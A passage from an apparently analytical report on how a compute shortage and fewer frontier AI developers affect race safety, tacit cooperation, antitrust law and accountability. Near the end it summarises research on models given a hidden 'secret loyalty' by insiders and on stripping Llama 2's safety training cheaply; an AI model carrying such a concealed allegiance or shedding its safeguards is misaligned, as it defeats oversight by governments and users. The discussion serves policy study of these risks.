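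A large enough discount has the opposite effect, because the rival can no longer compete. If two developers perform equally well, a 10 percent improvement in performance raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent. If the favoured developer performs nine times as well as its rival, the same improvement raises its chance only from 90 to 90.8 percent, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety instead. The rival also has little reason to spend on performance, and if *θ* is positive, its weaker system is less dangerous. As the favoured developer's price approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent, provided that a disaster harms developers by more than the loss of the prize.

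Such a discount would have to be enormous. With *β* = 0.5, performing nine times as well takes 81 times as much compute. Jensen and colleagues also tested a half-price deal for one developer and found that giving nobody a discount was safest when *θ* was high. The gap in cloud prices in 2026 was smaller than in that half-price deal. If small customers pay 50 percent more than large ones, as some may have done for SpaceX's chips, a large customer gets 1.5 times as much compute for the same money. That gives it a 55 percent chance of beating an otherwise equal rival, so the race stays nearly even.

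Priority access to chips can matter more than a discount, since a laboratory that cannot get any effectively faces an infinite price. But the leading developers all have plenty of chips. Even OpenAI, with 2.8 times SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025, would have only a 63 percent chance of winning a two-way race if both divided their compute the same way. Preferential deals could therefore put small laboratories out of contention while the leaders remained close enough to race.

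The benefit of a large discount also depends on the prize being fixed. If developers value better performance apart from winning, the favoured one may keep using its cheap compute to improve performance even after its rivals give up. Frontier developers probably do, because customers pay more for better models.

A cloud company can make the race safer by favouring the more careful developer if the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the two developers differ only slightly, subsidising the more careful one often reduces safety. If the more careful developer would also suffer more from a disaster, subsidising its rival is often better, because the careful developer will compromise less on safety to keep up.

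### An experiment on falling behind

In these models, developers calculate the best response to their rivals, but people may not. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired the participants as rival companies. In each round, each participant chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 more points. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

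The participant who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

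| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10 percent group, which they added after seeing early results, differed from the other two by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

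The prize may explain why such a high maximum risk deterred so few people. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with at most a 10 percent chance of a setback, even in the 90 percent group. That player's expected payoff rises to about 99 points.

The result in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 26 percent. This was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being ahead was instead associated with more Unsafe choices. Averaged over all situations, position had no clear effect.

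The rival's last move was a better predictor. A player who had chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The figure was only 1.3, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in the regression Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs. Part of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect pairs in which both people were inclined to take risks.

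The rules also gave losing players a reason to choose Unsafe other than catching up. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points each round at no risk. Real developers that fall behind can still cause harm and suffer the consequences. They also answer to boards and regulators, and have far more at stake than a £5 bonus. The experiment gives some reason to think that one company's risk-taking encourages another's, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes a company take more risks.

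It also cannot show whether more competitors would have made people less careful, because every race had two players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play versions of the game with two to five players. The share of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the models responded differently to being behind. Some could recite the rules but failed to keep track of the race or calculate their payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

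### Why a follower might gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about rivalry between states, explains when falling behind should make a competitor reckless. Each state starts at one of three levels of knowledge and has some chance of advancing each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful system it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. Until the state reaches the third level, where it has fully mastered the technology, the most powerful system is more likely to win than the weaker one but also more likely to cause a disaster.

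A disaster is worth −1 to both states, winning 0, and losing −*e*, where *e* is again enmity. In a simplified case, suppose a follower is certain to lose if it waits. Deploying now would win with probability *w* and cause a disaster with probability *δ*. Winning would leave it better off by *e*, and a disaster would leave it worse off by 1 − *e*, so it gambles if

*we* > *δ*(1 − *e*)

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, *δ* is 11 percent. The follower then needs a 44 percent chance of winning before it will gamble if enmity is 0.2, 11 percent if enmity is 0.5, and only 1.2 percent if enmity is 0.9.

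If the follower catches up, it can deploy a system of the same power with better understanding, and in that example the risk falls from 11 percent to 1 percent. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, catching up therefore reduces the shared risk when enmity between the rivals is high and the follower is fairly capable. When enmity is moderate or the follower has little chance of winning, the follower starts taking risks only once it has caught up, so catching up increases the shared risk.

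More dangerous technology can also make rivals more cautious. In another example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful systems if each deployment carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, holding back can be in the follower's interest, and above 20 percent it can be in the leader's too. A shortage that reduced safety testing and raised the risk from 16 to 21 percent might therefore lower the overall danger. These are best cases, though, because Stafford and colleagues assume that the rivals settle on the safest pattern of behaviour available to them.

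### The same number of developers, different risks

A shortage could leave one clear leader, two close rivals, or a leader with desperate followers. The table compares these outcomes, each with three developers, using the 1 and 11 percent risks from Stafford and colleagues' example. Leaders deploy systems they understand well, desperate followers deploy the most powerful ones they can build, and hopeless followers wait. For simplicity, every deployment goes ahead even if another developer has already won.

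| Field | Who deploys | Risk of a disaster in one round |
|---|---|---|
| One clear leader, two hopeless followers | The leader | 1% |
| Two close rivals, one hopeless follower | Both rivals | 2% |
| One leader, two desperate followers | All three | 22% |

If one desperate follower dropped out of the last field, leaving two developers, the risk would still be 12 percent. Three evenly matched developers deploying systems they understood well would produce a risk of only 3 percent, so a field of two can be more dangerous than a field of three. A leader facing desperate followers may also rush to win before one of them causes a disaster.

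Stafford and colleagues' three-player calculations also show that a single leader is safest when enmity is fairly low or the followers' technology is weak, and that a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the followers' technology is strong. In between, two leaders and one follower can be safest.

Close rivals look much more dangerous if a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. That model differs from Stafford and colleagues' mainly in what rivals gain by waiting. Stafford and colleagues' competitors learn to use the same technology more safely and can still win later, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model the race happens once and safety only slows a team down. Frontier developers release new AI models every few months, which gives them repeated chances to win, but a developer that expects one decisive breakthrough may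 see little point in waiting.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close rivals in compute at the end of 2025, while an open-weight developer that cannot rent 2,000 chips is more like a hopeless follower. The leading Chinese developers are harder to classify. They are only months behind, and if either government regards losing as a disaster in itself, enmity could be high. Export controls that slow these developers without putting them out of the race might then turn them into the desperate followers that Stafford and colleagues describe.

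A developer that expects a shortage to push it further behind may also gamble while it still has a chance. Stafford and colleagues warn that competitors with a temporary advantage have a reason to take more risks in the short term. Other countries could in principle help a follower catch up or help the leader pull away, but reducing enmity between the rivals may work better. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain in which the follower gives up the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is within certain limits.

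## Whether a few developers can agree to slow down

In Gan's model, three laboratories would all gain from slowing down together, but none would do it alone. If having fewer developers made a joint slowdown easier to achieve, consolidation could reduce the danger even if each developer remained as competitive as before. Economists have long studied the similar problem of how competing firms keep prices high without an enforceable contract.

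### How group size affects cooperation

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, set out the standard argument in a report for the European Commission. Suppose *n* equal firms sell the same product at a high price and share a total profit of π each period, so each earns π/*n*. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole π, but its rivals then cut their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit again. Each firm gives next period's profit a weight of δ, so at δ = 0.9 a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. Continuing to cooperate is worth

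(π/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [*n*(1 − δ)]

and cheating is worth π. Cooperation therefore lasts only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

In a larger group, each firm has a smaller share to lose and more of the market to take. A period is the time rivals need to notice a price cut and respond. The last column shows the longest that time can be if firms value next year's profits at 0.9 times this year's.

| Firms | Minimum weight on the next period | Slowest response that still deters cheating |
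|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.8 years |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 year |

Even ten firms could cooperate if they caught cheats within a year, so group size matters less when rivals can watch each other closely.

Which firms remain also matters. A firm with a share *s* of the profit needs a weight of at least 1 − *s*, so the smallest firm needs the highest weight. If the five leading developers shared profits in proportion to their compute at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI, with 10 percent, would need a weight of 0.90. If SpaceXAI left, Meta would be the smallest with 18 percent, and the highest weight needed would fall to 0.82. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would also leave four developers, but SpaceXAI would still need 0.90.

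The condition shows when cooperation can last, but firms may still fail to start it. Martinez Martinez and Normann treat group size as having a separate effect on each. Cooperating can become riskier in a larger group even when the condition still holds, since one distrustful member may be enough to end it.

### What happens in the laboratory

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier market experiments and reports new ones with two to five firms. As in the entry model described earlier, each participant chose how much to produce, and a higher total meant a lower price. Pairs colluded to some extent, groups of three produced about as much as self-interested firms would, and groups of four or five never colluded. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combines past results with two new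 experiments on 368 people. It finds that collusion fell from two firms to three, and again from three to four.

Practice does not seem to help larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth found that pairs gradually learned to collude over 1,200 rounds, but no group of four did so permanently. Managers may behave differently from students, though. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites an earlier experiment in which the difference between two and three firms was not statistically significant among managers.

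Letting players communicate changes the results a great deal. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had students set prices between 0 and 100, and whoever set the lowest price won the whole market. Most groups played the first half in silence, then could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round of the second half. From the 21st round of each half, there was a five-in-six chance of another round, which has the same effect as valuing each future round at about 0.83 times the one before it.

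| Firms | Weight required | Average selling price, silent | Average selling price, talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Under the standard condition, groups of four could have kept prices high without talking, and groups of eight could not have done so even by talking. In fact, the students in silent groups of four did not keep prices high, while those in groups of eight did when they could talk. Going from four firms to two raised the price by 44 without talking but by only 12 with it, and the increase of 12 was not statistically significant. So having fewer AI developers may add little to their ability to cooperate if they can talk to each other. If they cannot, a fall from five developers to four probably won't be enough to let them cooperate.

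The effect of talking can also last after the conversation ends. Fonseca and Normann let some groups of four talk in the first half of the experiment but not in the second. In the second half, these groups kept an average price of 67, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked.

### How a race differs from a price agreement

A price agreement can go on for decades, but a race may end when one developer makes a decisive breakthrough. Ivaldi and colleagues add a chance ρ each period that one of two firms makes an innovation that drives out the other. Extended to *n* firms, their condition becomes

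δ ≥ (1 − 1/*n*) / (1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, two firms need to give the future a weight of 0.625. Five firms need a weight of 1, which means caring about the future as much as the present. If ρ is greater than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of firms, no amount of patience is enough.

Even this condition is probably too optimistic for AI. It assumes that cheating does not affect the chance of a breakthrough, but a developer that secretly speeds up does so to reach the breakthrough first. Rivals can punish a price cut by cutting their own prices, but a developer that speeds up keeps the capability it has gained even if rivals speed up in response.

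Newcomers also threaten cooperation, because firms have less to lose from a price war if an entrant may soon take their profits anyway. In an example by Ivaldi and colleagues, a 50 percent chance of entry each period raises the minimum weight that two firms must place on future profits to keep cooperating from 0.5 to 0.67. A compute shortage could therefore make agreement easier by keeping new laboratories out.

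Scarce capacity has a more mixed effect on cooperation. A firm that is short of capacity gains less from undercutting its rivals, because it cannot serve all the customers it wins, but it is also less able to punish a rival that cheats. If laboratories had no spare chips, one that broke an agreement to slow down could not get far ahead in secret, but its rivals would struggle to catch up once they found out. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that unequal capacity makes cooperation harder.

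### When two firms pause and when they race

In one respect, developers have a stronger reason to cooperate than members of a price cartel do, because a disaster would also harm the developer that caused it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when that risk is enough to make two profit-seeking firms slow down without a government rule.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits occurs at a hazard rate λ. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

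If both firms race side by side, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, meaning they advance only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at *g*(α − β). Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth, so pacing together is better when the hazard λ is at least that large. A leader that slows down alone loses more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps advancing. It will slow down against a rival that always races only if λ is larger than that loss. When the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh set λ to the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

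| Hazard λ | Range if α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not a race in which both always go at full speed |

In the middle range, two firms can fail to cooperate even though both would prefer to. Suppose λ is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead, at exactly the level that safety can handle. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's numbers to show the value of that firm's future profits relative to its current rate of profit.

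| What the leader does | What follows | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Slows until its rival catches up | Both pace | 0.370 |
| Races from the start | Both race | 0.345 |
| Slows until its rival catches up | Both race | 0.340 |

Slowing down is worthwhile for the leading developer if it expects its rival to slow down afterwards too, but leaves it slightly worse off if the rival races. Having only two firms does not determine which response the leader should expect.

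Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead, because the firm behind keeps racing until it draws level. If capability is already far ahead of safety, both firms race, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Pacing becomes easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the danger is greater or the firms are more patient.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm can keep new models secret for a time *L* before release, it can race undetected and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds. With the numbers above, the firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 0.61 time units if the hazard is constant at 0.9, but only 0.09 if it is constant at 0.6. Secrecy does not rule out pacing if the hazard is above the upper limit, because a firm would rather hold back whatever its rival does.

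Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms, so they cannot show how much harder pacing would be for five. But the risk in their analysis depends on the most capable system, so if two firms paused and a third kept racing, the danger would eventually return.

### What developers agreed to in 2026

Leading developers discussed slowing down publicly in 2026. The commitments that followed were about monitoring and safety controls rather than speed.

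| Step | Who took part | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier letter, July | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | Nothing, since it is a request to the US government |
| Amodei's proposal, September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Letting outside evaluators work inside the company |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |

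According to Fudenberg and Koh, the letter's signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would require. They signed as individuals, so the letter did not bind their employers.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed evaluators inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (ANI, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also expressed support. Among the heads of the five leading developers, only Meta's had not backed the idea. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied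 an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model.

Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence two weeks later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Companies will monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check that the controls work, and submit to outside audits and a board review. The Accord has no penalties and lets companies develop as fast as they like, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. In September, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force.

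All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates signed, either directly or through a parent company. Nvidia, the sixth signatory, mainly supplies them. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although they own much of the compute that frontier developers rent. New laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence did not sign either, and no Chinese developer did.

Since October the signatories have agreed on dates for oversight measures, but they have not agreed to slow down. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will aim to have a board committee review their compliance. A federal task force announced in October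 is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time.

The five developers agreed on audits within weeks but did not agree on speed. This is only one episode, and the White House brought the companies together, so it cannot show whether the number of developers affected the outcome. But Meta's objection illustrates how a single developer with a million accelerators can make the others reluctant to slow down, however small the group.

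### Competition law

Competition law makes an explicit agreement harder. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products could break this law because it limits what customers can buy. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

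AI developers would argue that their agreement, unlike the carmakers', protected the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and claimed that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that an association cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. European law can exempt an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, but developers would find it hard to argue that a pact to slow AI development promotes progress.

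Courts also have reason to be suspicious of such an agreement. If all the leaders cut back on research together, they could sell the compute that research now uses and earn money from older models for longer. A sincere safety agreement and a cartel might look much the same from outside. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention already warn that intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

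Developers can still slow down individually. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that firms can coordinate tacitly by responding to each other's behaviour, without agreeing or even communicating. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model works this way. But in Fonseca and Normann's study, groups of four that did not communicate mostly failed to cooperate, so a law that discourages developers from talking may remove what would most help them cooperate. Hiring evaluators or auditing models raises fewer problems than agreeing on speed, which may partly explain why the companies' commitments went no further.

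A binding government rule would avoid most of the legal difficulty, because companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement. Congress could also grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to develop something more slowly. The Accord's published commitments do not include an exemption, and a voluntary accord could not override the Sherman Act even if they did.

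### Verification and rival states

Even a lawful agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Counting chips would not be enough, because the same chips train models and serve customers, so a data centre that had stopped frontier research could look as busy as before. Evaluators inside a company could see its unreleased models and how it divided its compute. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this shortens the delay before rivals learn of a breach. So although the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI set no speed limit, they may still help a future slowdown. Fewer frontier-scale sites would also be easier to monitor, although a company could move research to rented clusters elsewhere.

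Consolidation might leave a few American companies and a few Chinese ones. An American antitrust exemption could help the American companies cooperate, but it would not bind the Chinese ones. If American developers paused and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese developers would close the average American lead on Epoch AI's index in about seven months, or perhaps longer if their progress depends on copying American models.

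The American and Chinese governments could negotiate directly, which would reduce the number of parties to two. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the two countries. If so, their form of pacing would require the United States to hold back while Chinese developers caught up, whereas American export controls are meant to keep those developers behind. Each government would also need to know about the other country's unreleased models, and might not give foreign evaluators access to its own.

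Punishing a breach would also be harder. A company that catches its rival cheating can start racing again, but a government may fear it would already be too late. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to enforce a US–China agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy the other side's data centres. Such a threat might deter cheating, but a false accusation could then lead to an attack.

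## What concentration does to market power and accountability

Having fewer frontier developers could affect customers and the public even if it made no difference to the race. The remaining developers might charge more, gain political influence and face fewer outsiders able to challenge them, though they might also be easier to regulate. These effects depend largely on whether an advantage gained during a shortage lasts after the shortage ends.

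### Whether the advantage lasts

In the earlier example with 100 new units, the two leaders ended with 40 percent of all compute if suppliers served them first, 15 percentage points more than the 25 percent they got if suppliers cut every buyer equally. If the shortage then ends, the world's stock goes back to tripling every year, and the leaders get 25 percent of the new supply, that gain shrinks to 5 points after one year and 1.7 after two, because new chips soon outnumber the old ones.

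The gain lasts longer if compute brings in the money to buy more compute. Extra chips let a developer serve more customers, whose payments help it win the next contract. Let φ be the number of extra percentage points of new supply that the leaders win for each extra point of the existing stock they hold. If the stock grows *g*-fold a year, the leaders' gain is multiplied each year by

1/*g* + φ(1 − 1/*g*)

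| φ | Gain when the shortage ends | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 points | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 15 points | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 15 points | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 1.2 | 15 points | 17.0 | 19.3 | 21.8 |

The leaders keep their full gain only if φ is at least 1. A continuing shortage also makes the gain last longer. If the stock only doubled each year, half the gain would remain after a year even if φ were zero.

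Nobody has measured φ, and Anthropic's accounts give mixed evidence about it. Anthropic's revenue is nearly seven times what it spends on compute for paying customers. If an extra dollar of that compute brought in close to the average revenue, it would pay for several more dollars' worth of chips. But revenue has grown much faster than the compute bill, so much of the growth must have come from something else, such as better models or higher prices. Anthropic also began the year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute.

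Long contracts could become a burden if rents fall. While chips are scarce, Anthropic's commitments guarantee it supply that rivals cannot get. But if rents halved, a newcomer could rent the same capacity at the new price while Anthropic went on paying the old one. A shortage followed by a glut might therefore help new developers, if investors were still willing to fund them.

### Prices and terms for customers

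The entry model described earlier shows how exits affect prices. The table gives the margin on each unit in the model's first example, where *a* − *c* is 12 and *b* is 1. The last two columns assume that the chip supply limits total output to 7.5 units, that the remaining developers get all the chips, and that rents have not risen.

| Developers | Sales, ample chips | Margin, ample chips | Sales, scarce chips | Margin, scarce chips |
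|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

During the shortage, two developers sell as much as five would, at the same price, because the supply of chips limits sales. The harm comes when chips become plentiful, because the margin falls only from 4.5 to 4 with two developers left, whereas it would have fallen to 2 with five. Customers may mistake the small fall for a return to normal. A competition authority that watched only prices could miss the damage until the departed developers were hard to replace.

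Cheap open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge for routine work, so the leaders have pricing power mainly in tasks that only the newest models can do. If the shortage also drove out open-weight developers, their existing models would remain available but fall further behind the frontier every month.

Customers could also lose access altogether. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competition gives developers a very strong reason to sell better systems sooner and to more people. A developer without close rivals would lose less business by reserving its best model for itself or a few chosen customers. Companies that compete with those customers would then be at a disadvantage, however much they were willing to pay.

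### Suppliers with a stake in their customers

Cloud companies can profit from an AI developer both by renting it computing power and by owning part of it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, examined three such partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. It ordered the five companies to hand over information in January 2024, and its staff published the findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to the report, the partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and each cloud company also developed its own AI models.

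According to a passage quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025), the cloud companies had gained "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" to varying degrees. The developers had also agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. Tech Monitor reports that the terms made it harder for developers to switch suppliers or use several at once, and that the cloud companies could gain an advantage from sensitive technical and business information. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned that such deals could "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", according to the FTC.

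A stake can also weaken competition between the investor's models and its partner's. Suppose, using invented figures, that Google earns $10 from a Gemini customer who would switch to Claude if Gemini's price rose. Without any connection to Anthropic, Google would lose the whole $10. If it owned 15 percent of a rival that earned the same $10, and made $2 renting out the compute needed to serve that customer, it would get back $3.50 and have less reason to keep Gemini's price low. This effect has the same cause as the lower enmity in the race models, so a stake may improve safety while raising prices.

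The FTC's data run only to September 2024, before the present shortage. Since then the largest developers have become less dependent on any one supplier. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025, and Anthropic now rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Scarcity probably helped, because no single cloud company could meet their demand. But the sums have also grown, with Anthropic committing $225 billion to Amazon and Google, over ten times the investment that the FTC counted across all three partnerships. A small laboratory with one supplier lacks these alternatives, and a cloud company short of chips has a financial reason to put the developer it partly owns ahead of other customers.

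### Fewer people able to object

Developers depend on skilled staff, which gives those staff some power over them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that protests by Google employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. A threat to resign is more effective when other companies are hiring. If the number of frontier developers fell from five to two, an engineer who left one over its safety practices would have one other to approach instead of four. Some staff have started their own laboratories instead, as former OpenAI staff did with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, but a compute shortage makes that harder for people who are less well known.

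Outside researchers would have less to study if open-weight developers left. Anyone can examine a published model without the developer's permission, whereas a closed developer can limit what outsiders test or withdraw their access. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for $200, using a single GPU. The public learned how weak those protections were, but anyone with bad intentions could remove them the same way. Fewer open models would therefore also mean less misuse of this kind.

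Developers' political influence may also grow as their number falls. If weaker regulation is worth $1 billion to the industry and five firms share the gain equally, each gains $200 million, so none would profit from funding a $300 million lobbying campaign alone. With two firms, each would gain $500 million and could profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. Five firms can still split the cost, since American competition law generally lets rivals lobby together, though it might forbid them from agreeing to slow AI development.

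*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how concentration could worsen over time, though it presents this as an unlikely extreme. In this scenario, governments that want economic growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use that advantage to buy firms in other industries, and security concerns then draw them into partnership with the state. Eventually the companies can harm a firm or even a country by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho notes that the scenario depends on how hard and expensive it is to catch up with the leading models. A lasting compute shortage would make catching up more expensive.

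A government that relies on the firms it regulates may hesitate to punish them. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts went to four developers, so it could suspend one and turn to the other three. If only one supplier were capable, suspending it would leave the armed forces without frontier AI. The US government could reduce this dependence by building its own systems, but none of the public compute programmes described earlier is near the necessary scale.

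### Control of the most capable AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the most extreme abuse of concentrated power, the seizure of a state. Anyone attempting this has so far needed many people to cooperate, and coups have failed because soldiers refused to fire or officials refused to work. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

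Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while governments and armies adopted them. Or a few people could keep sole access to AI that was far better than any other at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

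The number of developers makes little difference to a president who demands obedient military systems, since he could buy them even in a competitive market. It matters more for secret loyalties, because a rival has the skill and the motive to expose them. Suppose each rival independently has a 30 percent chance of detecting a secret loyalty, and a government inspector, if there is one, has a 50 percent chance.

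| Developers | Chance of detection by rivals alone | Chance with an inspector as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 88% |
| 3 | 51% | 76% |
| 2 | 30% | 65% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

With these invented numbers, three developers and an inspector are about as good at finding hidden loyalties as five developers without an inspector. Rivals may be worse at this than the numbers assume, because they cannot see one another's unreleased models and may all miss the same trick.

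Whether one developer has exclusive access to powerful AI depends more on how far ahead it is than on how many developers there are. If one of five developers is years ahead, the other four offer little protection against a monopoly, whereas two equal developers could each prevent the other from gaining one. This conflicts directly with Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a large lead makes the leader safer.

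Forethought examines what would happen if all Western work on artificial general intelligence moved into one project. The merger would remove competitors that could expose misconduct, and it would bring the project closer to the US government. The president has limited time, so each project gets more official attention when there are fewer of them. Government and developer would then be less able to check each other. The project's rules could require it to let many companies sell access to its models, and could bar it from political lobbying. But these limits would be policy choices that a project with enormous power might abandon, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

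A single project might protect its models better, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more valuable target, so China might try harder to steal from it. Forethought thinks centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but considers this very uncertain and thinks nobody should be confident of the opposite either.

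Safety improved most in the race models when the number of developers fell from two to one, but by the concentrated-power argument that step also does the most harm, because it removes the last rival. A shortage is unlikely to leave only one developer. A drop from five developers to three would probably have smaller effects on the dangers of both racing and concentrated power.

### The case for a field that is easy to inspect

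Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest part of AI for a government to regulate. Algorithms and data can be copied for almost nothing, but chips are physical objects that a regulator can count. Large training runs need thousands of them, housed in buildings that use a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres of roughly 100 megawatts or more in 2023. Whoever controls a chip can also refuse to let others use it, so a regulator can enforce a rule by having a cloud company cut off a developer's access.

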